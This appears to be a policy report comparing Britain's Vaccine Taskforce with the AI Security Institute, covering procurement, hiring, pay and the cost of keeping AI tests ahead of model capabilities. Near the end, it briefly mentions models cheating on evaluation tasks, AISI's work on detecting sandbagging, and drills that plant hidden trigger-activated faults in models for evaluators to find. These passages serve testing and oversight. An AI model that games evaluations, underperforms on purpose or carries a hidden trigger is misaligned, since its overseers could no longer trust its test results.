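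Even with the increase, AISI spends far less than the Vaccine Taskforce did, so different freedoms would help it. The advance payments in the first five vaccine contracts would cover AISI's planned £60 million a year for 15 years. Its budget for 2025/26 was smaller than the £70 million that the business department could approve for a single investment before the pandemic, so a panel of four ministers would have no investments to approve. DSIT may work to different limits, but the £10 million threshold for Cabinet Office approval is the only one in the table that a large purchase of computing power might reach.

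The AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, so the department's accounting officer answers for its spending, as the business department's did for the Vaccine Taskforce. But the institute has more than £15 million for research grants, which fall outside procurement law because a grant is not a purchase. Since 2025 DSIT has also given itself more freedom to move research money between years and away from disappointing projects.

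### Whether slow purchasing has held testing back

There is little public evidence that it has. The Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations within four months of Hogarth's appointment, which suggests it could make small agreements quickly. By spring 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. The delays the institute has described come mainly from the testing itself, for example when a surprising result leads to extra weeks of manual work.

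Slow purchasing could still do harm that nobody records, since an institute that cannot hire a biologist in time may run a narrower test. But faster approval during an evaluation would not help much, because AISI's quick round of automated tests takes one or two weeks, and even the Vaccine Taskforce's accelerated approval took seven to nine days. An evaluation body therefore has to buy nearly everything before the model arrives.

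It therefore needs to spend at risk. It might reserve computers for a release that the developer then postpones, keep specialists on call who turn out not to be needed, or build tests for an ability that models do not acquire for years. These losses would be tiny compared with Braintree's, but an auditor could make any of them look foolish. A permanent body can be open about such losses. The chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, says that redirecting money from projects that fail is part of good stewardship, and expects the agency's board to protect its appetite for risk as well as scrutinise its spending.

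### Whether AI testers should have looser rules

The case for relaxing the rules is strongest when a new danger appears and only one or two firms can test for it. A competition would then take months and probably produce the obvious winner. After the July 2026 incidents, for example, an evaluator might reasonably have wanted a security company to examine its test environment within days.

The law already allows for much of this. The Procurement Act 2023, which replaced the 2015 regulations in February 2025, permits direct awards when only one supplier can do the work, and in cases of extreme urgency that the buyer could not have foreseen. A permanent evaluation body will struggle to use the second exemption for routine work, because AI companies predictably release new models every few months. It can instead hold a competition in advance to choose several suppliers and agree prices, then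 call on them when a new model is released. Boardman wanted emergency buyers to return to competition as soon as they could, and an evaluation body can use competition from the start.

Direct awards also damage trust, even when the buyer has done nothing wrong. Boardman saw no evidence that officials had awarded contracts through favouritism, but the review relied mainly on interviews with people who had run the programmes and was not a forensic investigation. Boardman also listed reasons the public might suspect favouritism, including slow publication of contracts and incomplete records of conflicts of interest. Boardman blamed the poor paperwork partly on overworked buying teams and proposed giving each team its own administrative staff to keep the records, which a small institute could do cheaply.

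Many potential suppliers for AI testing have ties to the companies whose models are being tested, a further problem that vaccine buying largely lacked. Google rents out computing power and makes frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft, the other large cloud companies, have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Specialist testing firms often work for developers as well as governments, and a firm that depends on a developer for most of its income has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

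The British government has accepted such ties elsewhere. It is spending £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from AISI, but if AISI relied on similar help, it would find it harder to publish a damaging result about either company. AISI could reduce that risk by asking every contractor to declare its income from AI developers and publishing the answers with the contract. These checks might add a week or two to a purchase, which matters little if the institute buys months before it needs the work.

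## Bringing experts in from outside government

Quick funding was of little use to officials who could not judge which vaccines were promising. In April 2020 the Vaccine Taskforce was a small team of civil servants under Alexandra Jones, the business department's director of science, research and innovation. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Kate Bingham wrote that these officials had little expertise in the drug industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance gave them an advisory board of outside experts, which met by video every two weeks. Bingham, who sat on the board, came to think the team itself needed people from industry.

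### Who did what in the Vaccine Taskforce

On 5 May 2020, the health secretary asked Bingham to chair a revised taskforce. She accepted the next day on four conditions: a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications in advance. As far as she knows, the government held no open competition for the post. She worked unpaid and stayed a month longer than planned.

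Bingham recruited the industry experts, while Nick Elliott, the director general, built up the Whitehall side. The table shows the steering group they assembled.

| Member | Job | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Bingham | Chair | Life-sciences investor |
| Clive Dix | Deputy chair, leading the choice of vaccines | Biotech executive |
| Ian McCubbin | Manufacturing | Former head of global manufacturing at the drug company GSK |
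| Steve Bates | Industry advice | Chief executive of the BioIndustry Association |
| Divya Chadha Manek | Clinical trials | National Institute for Health Research |
| Nick Elliott | Director general | Military, Network Rail, Ministry of Defence |
| Madelaine McTernan | Contracts and negotiation | UK Government Investments |
| Ruth Todd | Programme management and security | Ministry of Defence |
| Tim Colley | International relations | Former diplomat |
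| Dan Osgood | Business cases | Business department |
| Jonathan Van-Tam | Clinical and public health advice | Deputy chief medical officer |

Only four of the 11 came from industry, and the wider team had a similar mix. In December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office, and about 80 of them (40%) came from outside the civil service. These were mostly contractors and secondees (staff on temporary loan from a company, university or other body). Industry advisers introduced some of them, and consultancies on the government's approved list supplied others. Headcounts differ between sources, partly because the team kept growing. The Vaccine Taskforce's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group* gives 270 staff in September 2021.

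The taskforce therefore relied on Whitehall as well as its private-sector recruits. Civil servants handled the contracts and wrote business cases that often ran to more than 100 pages. The taskforce also needed a licence to buy vaccines. Public Health England already held one for ordinary vaccination programmes, and its staff had to help the taskforce obtain its own. Public Health England complained that people with experience of getting vaccines to the public did not always have a place on the taskforce's senior boards, and they gained regular senior representation only in September 2020.

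### What the outsiders knew

Choosing vaccines was the clearest case. When Bingham arrived, officials had already asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the world's candidates. She gave the job to Dix's team, whose members could interpret early trial data, judge whether a company could manufacture at scale, and call people they knew in the industry. The standard Whitehall business case had sections on strategy, economics, commercial terms and management, but none on science, so the team's due diligence supplied the missing scientific assessment.

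Both sides contributed to the deals. The industry experts outlined each deal, including any help the company needed with factories and trials. McTernan then negotiated the legal terms with help from a commercial law firm. McTernan had worked in both the private and public sectors, so the division between the two sides was not a strict one.

The outsiders' knowledge of manufacturing was practical. In late 2020, for example, the taskforce sent specialists to a Halix plant in continental Europe to help it produce more of the AstraZeneca vaccine, a job few career officials could have done.

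Bingham found a "nearly complete absence" of scientific, industrial, commercial and manufacturing skills among civil servants and ministers. She was partly defending her own record against hostile briefings, which is a reason to discount her claim somewhat. But the government had set up the taskforce because it doubted that the civil service knew enough to secure vaccines quickly, and a November 2020 review by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority attributed the taskforce's success to expertise and agility.

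The original outside experts did not stay. Dix took over as chair when Bingham left but, according to Bingham, never received a formal letter of engagement, and resigned. Bingham accuses officials of then systematically removing the industry experts, and she doubts that real expertise lay behind the decision to cancel the Valneva contract shortly before its trial succeeded. The steering group still had outside experience in October 2021, with Sir Richard Sykes, a former chief executive of GSK, as chair, and with scientific and manufacturing advisers. But none of the four original industry members remained, compared with three of the seven from the public sector. A unit that borrows experts should therefore expect them to leave before its public-sector members.

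### Recruiting AI researchers in 2023

Ian Hogarth had a similar gap to fill at the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. As Hogarth reported that September, Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director but kept a university post, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, agreed to come on secondment. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft or AI safety organisations.

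Like Bingham, Hogarth needed people who understood government. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director. The taskforce called itself a start-up, but it remained under normal Treasury controls and the department's usual appointment rules.

The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total passed 50 after 11 weeks and reached 150 by the taskforce's second report at the end of October. That is good evidence that the government could attract experienced people quickly, which many had doubted. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in May that nobody in government could get the technology right.

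However, total years of experience is a weak measure of a team's ability. Two very different teams, one of 15 people with ten years each and one of 50 people with three, would have the same total. A team of 30 also adds 30 years to its total every year without hiring anyone. And the experience may not fit the job, since someone who has spent five years training large models may never have designed a test for biological risks. For a permanent body, it would be more useful to know how long people stay and how many of them can lead an evaluation in each risk area.

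### The hiring exemption

The civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI obtained an exemption. AISI approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. The institute wanted to hire researchers who were used to starting a job within a week of applying.

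Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed technical skills that it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to pilot "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided that their roles and the selection method met conditions set in advance, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission then expanded the pilot, allowed DSIT more exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

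The exemption removes the need for a competition, but candidates must still be assessed. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists one or two skills tests and two to four interviews for technical jobs, which would be hard to fit into a week, although the institute adapts the process to each candidate. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Some jobs also require security vetting, which usually calls for at least two years' recent residence in Britain at the lower levels and ten at the highest. A foreign specialist may therefore start soon but be unable to work on the most sensitive material.

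It is hard to judge how widely AISI uses the exemption. The Civil Service Commission's monthly list, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), covers senior posts, such as a 24-month appointment of a data director at the water regulator. Most AISI researchers presumably rank below that threshold. The Commission's article about the pilot, which partly advertises the Commission's own flexibility, gives no number of hires and no hiring times.

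Exceptions also fit poorly with AISI's permanent status. The Civil Service Commission intends them for urgent, short-term needs and for specialists who tackle particular problems, and describes them as a way to obtain rare skills for a fixed period. That suited the Vaccine Taskforce's work very well. An institute that fills its core posts this way may have to hold a competition later for a job that someone is already doing well, or let that person go.

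### Pay, size and departures

Quicker hiring does not address pay. AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pensions. That rate is generous, but it does not apply to the allowance. If half of a £145,000 package were allowance, the pension contribution would be about £21,000, compared with £42,000 if the whole package were base salary.

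Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. An offer of $2 million would be about ten times the institute's top pay rate below senior leadership. So a sense of mission can outweigh a very large pay gap, at least for some people and for a while. However, the interviews were with institute staff, so they leave out people who chose the companies' offers.

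The government could pay researchers more, but their salaries would soon reach those of the senior officials above them. In February 2026, DSIT advertised for a director general to oversee all its work on AI and emerging technology, at up to £174,000, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (2026). That is only 20% more than AISI already pays its best-paid researchers.

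The institute has nevertheless grown. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* counted just over 30 technical researchers in 2024, and by mid-2026 the AI Security Institute gave the figure as more than 100. (The New York Times put the entire staff at roughly 100, so one of the counts is probably loose.)

The AI Security Institute's leadership changed almost completely between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director by the following May. In November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving after about two years to return to California.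 Jade Leung, who had joined in October 2023, gave up the full-time job of chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. Gal is no longer research director, and in October the institute was inviting expressions of interest for a research director.

Frustration with pay or bureaucracy does not seem to have driven these departures. Irving cited family reasons, called AISI his favourite job to date and thought that friction with the rest of government had eased as the institute produced results. The Cabinet Office attributed Leung's change of role to personal circumstances. Public farewells are seldom very frank, but Irving stayed on as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair, so the institute did not lose all their knowledge. A few leaders' departures are a poor guide to turnover among other staff, for which there seems to be no public figure.

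### Why borrowed experts suit an emergency better

A vaccine expert could work for the government for seven months and return to industry with their skills still current. The taskforce could finish its most urgent work before constant staff turnover became a serious problem.

A standing body has to keep recruiting and training replacements for as long as it exists. Suppose a new evaluator needs four months to become fully productive. Someone on a one-year secondment then spends a third of it learning the job, compared with a sixth for someone who stays two years and a fifteenth for someone who stays five. A technical team of 100 must hire 50 people a year to stay the same size if its members stay two years on average, but only 20 if they stay five. Senior researchers have to interview and train these hires, which leaves less time for testing.

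Very long stays also have a drawback. AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, so the knowledge that recruits bring from AI companies gradually goes out of date. Conferences, joint research with outsiders and early access to models keep them partly up to date. Irving came to believe that there was far more scope for independent research than he had assumed while at DeepMind, but he still thought that work requiring full access to a frontier model's internals went most smoothly inside a company.

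Software can preserve some of what experts know after they leave. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. A recruit from one of those organisations may already know how to use it. Personal trust is much harder to hand over. Bingham thought the vaccine experts' relationships with companies were essential, and the experts took those relationships with them when they left.

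Bingham complained that Whitehall promotes people who move quickly between roles and rewards procedure over specialist skill. An evaluation body needs senior grades for people who become very good at testing, because following Whitehall's pattern would turn its best testers into managers.

### Choosing between the options

Fixed terms fit the exemption and the idea of a tour of duty, but people start looking for their next job well before the term ends. For the reasons above, three-year terms work better than one-year terms. They work better still if they are renewable and staggered, so that the chief scientist and the chief technology officer do not leave in the same year.

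Special pay scales can keep outside experts in government longer. Since the government cannot match what AI companies pay, it would probably get the most for its money by raising pay for staff who have been there two or three years, when they are fully trained and most attractive to other employers. A signing bonus would attract more applicants but do little to keep those who are hired.

Rotation lets staff refresh their skills without leaving the institute for good. Gal's joint post with Oxford was one version of this, and in 2024 AISI planned exchanges with its Canadian counterpart. Bingham wanted to require mid-level officials to spend at least two years in industry before promotion. AI testers would learn the most inside a frontier developer, but that would also create the worst conflicts of interest, so universities and non-profits are safer hosts. The institute could also rehire former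 staff who stay in the field. Peter Wallich, once a senior risk adviser at AISI, now mentors safety researchers in Britain and America for a US non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

Outside contractors are best for rare skills and sudden peaks of work. Relying on them for core work is risky, as the pandemic's contact-tracing service found. Civil Service World's *NHS Test and Trace still ‘heavily reliant’ on consultants, NAO says* (2021) reported that consultants still made up 45% of the service's central staff in April 2021. Managers blamed skills shortages and low civil service pay, both of which AISI also faces.

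A sensible arrangement would combine these approaches. AISI would keep a permanent core in each risk area, on special pay, to maintain the tools and deal with the developers, and would add researchers and contractors on fixed terms. The core has to be large enough for the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against spreading them across too many new tasks, such as funding research or putting AI into public services. If the core had too few people available to judge a contractor's test of a biological risk, AISI would be in much the same position as the officials who gave the vaccine survey to management consultants.

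## Working towards an endpoint, and working without one

The Vaccine Taskforce had an endpoint, a result fixed in advance that would show whether its mission had succeeded. Outside experts could agree to join for a few months because they expected the job to end. An AI evaluation body has no such endpoint, so it needs other ways to set priorities and judge its progress.

### What the Vaccine Taskforce could count

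Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute much of the unit's success to clear, measurable aims, such as the number of doses delivered by a set date. The written objectives were vaguer. In June 2020 Boris Johnson asked Kate Bingham to make sure Britain could vaccinate its whole population, or the relevant parts of it, "as soon as is practicable". This objective, as it appears in the UK government's review, had no number of doses and no date. Progress was still easy to measure, because nobody could dispute whether the MHRA had approved a vaccine, how many doses had arrived or when the first patient received one.

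A goal like this makes it easier to choose between options. Because speed mattered most, the taskforce first ruled out vaccines that could not enter trials in 2020. For the same reason, it paid to install larger bioreactors (the vessels in which cells produce the vaccine) temporarily in Oxford Biomedica's existing plant rather than wait for new buildings. That plant made an estimated 76 million of the 100 million AstraZeneca doses Britain ordered.

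The goal also gave officials a simple way to judge exceptions to the normal rules, by asking whether they would bring doses sooner. Faster committees and contracts awarded without competition passed that test in the summer of 2020, but they would have been harder to defend once Britain had plenty of vaccine.

Counting doses also showed when to stop buying. Britain has about 67 million people, so giving everyone two doses would take about 134 million. The original orders from Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Moderna added up to 157 million. By January 2021 the MHRA had approved all three vaccines, so the other 210 million doses on order were not needed for the first campaign, provided the three companies delivered. In practice the calculation was rougher because advice on who should receive which vaccine changed, and the count could not show which contract to drop first.

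### How boosters and variants moved the goal

The taskforce's first objective was originally to obtain vaccines "as quickly as possible". By the time the taskforce closed, officials had changed this to obtaining vaccines to "achieve lasting immunity", because adults needed boosters. Immunity fades and the virus changes, so work towards lasting immunity has no completion date.

Each booster campaign had countable targets, and the taskforce handled the first campaign much as it had the original purchases. It spent £19.3 million on a trial of seven vaccines as boosters. Interim results arrived in mid-August 2021, the government ordered another 35 million Pfizer doses on 23 August, and the campaign began on 14 September. But two more campaigns followed in 2022. The approved cost of the programme rose from £5.2 billion to £6.1 billion, and the 2021 spending review set vaccine budgets through to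 2025.

Variants had a similar effect. The deal with CureVac was meant to produce vaccines against new variants quickly, and in 2022 Britain began using updated vaccines that targeted two versions of the virus. By then the programme had started to resemble AI testing, with repeated rounds of work against a changing target. Ministers moved vaccine supply to a permanent agency that October.

### The Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre

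The taskforce invested more than £405 million in manufacturing towards its third objective, which covered future pandemics as well as this one. Some of the results are easy to measure. For example, a Wockhardt plant in Wales put more than 87 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine into vials. The Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre (VMIC) in Oxfordshire is much harder to judge.

VMIC was already receiving public money when the pandemic began. The emergency funding gave the centre a second purpose, supplying vaccines during the pandemic, which it could serve only by opening early. That purpose had largely gone by the second payment, in March 2021, because Britain was already vaccinating people with doses made elsewhere. Preparing for future pandemics could still justify the money, since nobody had defined how much capacity would be enough.

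Catalent, which bought the centre in 2022, planned to invest about £120 million and make other treatments there as well as vaccines. That June the government announced a partnership with Moderna, under which the company would build its own research and manufacturing centre in Britain and guarantee NHS patients access to its COVID-19 vaccines. Britain now relied on private companies for much of the capacity it had once planned to build with public money.

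The sale looks like a failure if the aim was a national centre dedicated to vaccines, but sensible if the alternative was to pay indefinitely for a factory with little to make. Which view is right depends on how quickly Catalent could switch the site to a new vaccine in an emergency. The government's review covers only the company's plans and leaves the long-term part of the third objective to a separate evaluation.

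The review does give totals for investment, including more than £500 million from private companies, but these measure spending rather than the country's readiness. A drill would have been a better endpoint. The government could have required the centre to produce, say, a million doses of an unfamiliar vaccine within 100 days, and to repeat the exercise every few years.

### Why AI testing has no finish line

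Some AI policies have numerical goals. Coleman and Lawrence want the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to publish a target for computing and electricity within six months, alongside Britain's existing target of six gigawatts of capacity. There is no comparable figure for how much evaluation is enough.

Evaluating frontier AI has no endpoint, partly because new models keep arriving. METR, an American non-profit that was called ARC Evals when it became one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners, keeps a public chart of what leading models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that it added more than 20 models to the chart between March 2025 and May 2026 and still had not measured three recent ones.

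The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

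Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The estimate of *h* is reliable only if the tests include enough tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated, and *h* could be almost any large number.

METR's own tests saturated within months of an update. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was calling the set nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable.

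A reassuring result also goes out of date quickly. Evidence that the Pfizer vaccine worked applied to tens of millions of identical doses, but evidence about one AI model may not apply to the next, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. AISI's tests found no harmful spontaneous behaviour, but that result held for only seven months.

A model can change after release. Its developer may retrain it, alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and anyone who downloads an open model can do all three.

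The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. A test just before release may therefore come too late, because the company could already have been using the model internally for weeks.

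The methods are still unsettled too. The international network of government evaluation bodies did not finish its first best-practice guidance until July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members who met in Seoul that month still raised open questions about how to test AI agents.

### What it costs to keep tests hard enough

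In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend held, tests would need to measure time horizons of about 270 hours a year later just to match the best models.

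The table shows how this would affect human baselines. It assumes an evaluation body wants 30 tasks at the current time horizon, with three people completing each one at £100 an hour.

| Months from November 2026 | Time horizon | Full-time work per attempt | Cost of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | Under a week | £240,000 |
| 6 | 86 hours | 2 weeks | £770,000 |
| 12 | 270 hours | 7 weeks | £2.4 million |
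| 18 | 860 hours | 22 weeks | £7.7 million |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 68 weeks | £24 million |

AISI could easily afford the first few rows. The last row covers only one set of tasks and would take more than a quarter of AISI's funding, which will average about £90 million a year with the money promised in October. These figures are also too low, because testers have to pay people who fail as well as those who succeed.

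Time would become a problem before money did. After about 16 months, a person working full time would need 3.6 months to finish a single task at the time horizon. By the time they finished, the horizon would have doubled again, so the baseline would already be out of date.

The trend may not hold. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, tests would need to reach roughly 100 hours after a year, which is much more manageable.

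The estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that size would make each row of the table only about four months earlier or later, which matters little for planning.

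Equal proportional increases in task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This suggests that some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. It is weaker evidence against the recent trend, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes. However, few of the tasks were long enough to show what happens beyond a day or two.

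A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the length of tasks that models could complete at OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google. If that is right, evaluators might learn more from shorter, messier tasks than from 270-hour ones.

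Messier tasks need less human baselining but more human marking, because a computer cannot easily check the answers. Models are not yet much help in designing tests. METR asked them to invent new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluation body should therefore expect the cost of skilled staff to keep rising even if it abandons very long tasks.

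### Interim targets

A body without an endpoint can still have interim targets, but it can meet any of them without testing models well. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first target was a date, the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, ministers also used that date to put pressure on companies, encouraging them to publish their safety policies before the summit.

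Such a deadline tests only whether something exists on the day. A company can meet it with a vague document, and an evaluation body can meet it with an impressive demonstration that is never repeated. Companies may also fail to publish any document, even after publicly promising one. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only 12 that had done so by December 2025.

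A target of publishing a report before each major release would measure coverage, but it could lead to arguments about which releases are major. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. That is a sensible priority, but under a formal target, a developer could describe an important model as a minor update, and the institute could dismiss a model it had missed as unimportant.

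AISI could also miss this target through no fault of its own. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to Coleman and Lawrence, American export controls had already cut it off from Anthropic's new models in June. An institute under pressure to publish might accept very limited access to have something to report. It would do better to list every frontier release and state what access it had to each, or why it had none. METR already names some of the models it has not measured.

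A fixed turnaround time would encourage testers to work quickly, possibly too quickly. METR could in theory run all its tasks on a model in about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people check any run where the model may have cheated. The easiest way to finish sooner is to skip those checks, and nobody reading the result would notice. Testers could also start counting late, or abandon a difficult evaluation so that it never enters the average. A turnaround target should therefore run from the first day of access and include unfinished evaluations.

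No institute can repeat every test after every update, so an evaluation body needs a rule for when to retest. It could start from developers' safety policies, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and retest a model whenever it approaches a threshold.

A trigger based on change is easier to avoid. Suppose a developer must submit a model for retesting whenever an update raises its score by 10%. Five updates of 9% each would raise the score by 54% without triggering a test. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one that outsiders tested. It should also cover changes to safeguards and tools, which can make a model more dangerous without raising its score.

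The tests themselves need regular renewal, and an evaluation body could set a target for how much room they have left. If the longest reliable task takes *L* hours and the best model has a time horizon of *h* hours, the number of months before the tests saturate is:

3.6 × log₂(*L*/*h*)

In January 2026, METR's tests were reliable up to 16 hours and the best model was at about five hours. The formula would have projected that the tests would last six more months, but they lasted a little over three because progress came in jumps. A cautious body that needs six months might therefore aim for tests projected to last a year.

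This target could be gamed too. A faulty task that can't be completed will keep every model's score down and make the tests look harder than they are. Evaluators should count a task only after at least one person has completed it.

The number of problems found is another tempting but unreliable target. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which is valuable work. But a rising total could mean either better testers or more dangerous models, and it doesn't show how many problems the testers missed.

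Drills could measure that. An outside team would train hidden faults into a model, such as a willingness to help with hacking when a user mentions a particular phrase, and the evaluators would try to find them. AISI's comparison of methods for detecting sandbagging suggests that AISI could run such drills. If evaluators found 18 of 20 planted faults, their success rate would be 90%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The outside team would have to invent new kinds of fault each time, because evaluators who knew what to expect could improve their scores without getting better at finding real dangers.

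## How much of the success was due to the taskforce design

Ministers who cite the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what such units can achieve assume that its design caused its success. The dates on which governments signed deals and began vaccinating give that idea some support. But vaccines had other advantages in 2020, and Britain ran several other pandemic programmes in a similar way with much worse results.

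### Who signed first

The table shows when six buyers reached deals in 2020 for the three vaccines Britain used most. The dates come from the UK government's review of the taskforce.

| Buyer | AstraZeneca | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 May | 20 July | 16 or 30 November |
| United States | 20 May | 22 July | 11 August |
| Canada | 25 September | 5 August | 5 August |
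| European Union | 14 August | 11 November | 25 November |
| Israel | 20 November | 13 November | 17 June |
| China | 6 August | None | None |

Britain was first to agree terms for two of the three vaccines, AstraZeneca's and Pfizer's, and the United States followed within days. The European Union, which was negotiating for 27 countries, took 89 days longer than Britain with AstraZeneca and 114 days longer with Pfizer. So the two governments with mission taskforces led on those vaccines. Britain was slow to sign with Moderna, partly because it had put Pfizer first. The review gives two dates for that deal, one before the EU's and one after it.

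Britain's lead is also smaller when measured by final contracts instead of preliminary terms. Britain signed its supply contract with AstraZeneca on 28 August, a day after the EU signed its own. It signed with Pfizer in October, at most six weeks before the EU approved its contract. The preliminary terms probably still helped. In January 2021 AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said Britain's earlier agreement had given the company three extra months to fix problems in the British supply chain. Soriot had a reason to say so, since AstraZeneca was then far behind on deliveries to the EU.

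Britain gave its first approved vaccination on 8 December 2020. The review calls this a world first in one place and a first for the western world in another. The second claim is safer, because Russia and China had already begun using their own vaccines. The United States and Canada started on 14 December, Israel on 19 December and most of the EU on 27 December.

These countries all started with the Pfizer vaccine, and their starting dates depended more on when each country's regulator approved it than on how early each government signed for it. Israel signed last, 116 days after Britain, but started vaccinating only 11 days after Britain did and soon led the world in the share of people vaccinated. It had agreed to share data from its campaign with Pfizer and reportedly paid a high price.

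Britain's experience with COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines jointly, is better evidence for making separate deals. The taskforce paid a £65 million deposit towards up to 27 million doses. The first doses, about 500,000 of the Pfizer vaccine, arrived in June 2021, six months after Britain had started vaccinating with doses it bought itself. A government that relied on COVAX would have waited much longer, although COVAX was short of vaccine partly because rich countries had made their own deals.

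### How independent the verdicts are

The main review of the Vaccine Taskforce is the government's assessment of its own work, and it does not estimate what would have happened without a taskforce. It also contains less serious errors, which are probably typing mistakes and do not change the overall story. It gives 2 December 2020 as the approval date for both the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines, but the MHRA approved AstraZeneca's on 30 December. It also credits vaccines with saving 123,100 lives in England by September 2020, before the vaccination campaign had begun.

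An earlier assessment, the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020), had even closer ties to the people it judged. Sir Richard Sykes wrote it after Kate Bingham asked him to review the taskforce's strategy and goals, and he later chaired the taskforce.

The National Audit Office was independent, but its value-for-money verdict also covered the vaccination campaign, which the taskforce did not run. Good value for money also doesn't show that the taskforce design was responsible, because a different organisation might have done as well.

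The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, has now examined the question too. Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026), on vaccines and treatments, came out on 16 April. In the accompanying *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett attributed the vaccine success to six things:

- decades of earlier research around the world
- Britain's scientific and clinical research base
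- existing networks of experts
- the temporary taskforces, above all the Vaccine Taskforce
- the government's willingness to spend at risk
- the MHRA's new approach to authorising vaccines

Of the six factors Hallett listed, only the taskforces and the decision to spend money before success was certain are part of the design that later governments want to copy. Hallett did not rank the six, but recommended setting up specialist taskforces quickly in the next pandemic. Starmer (2026), then prime minister, responded by crediting the life sciences industry, the public health system and its staff.

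### Other reasons the vaccines came quickly

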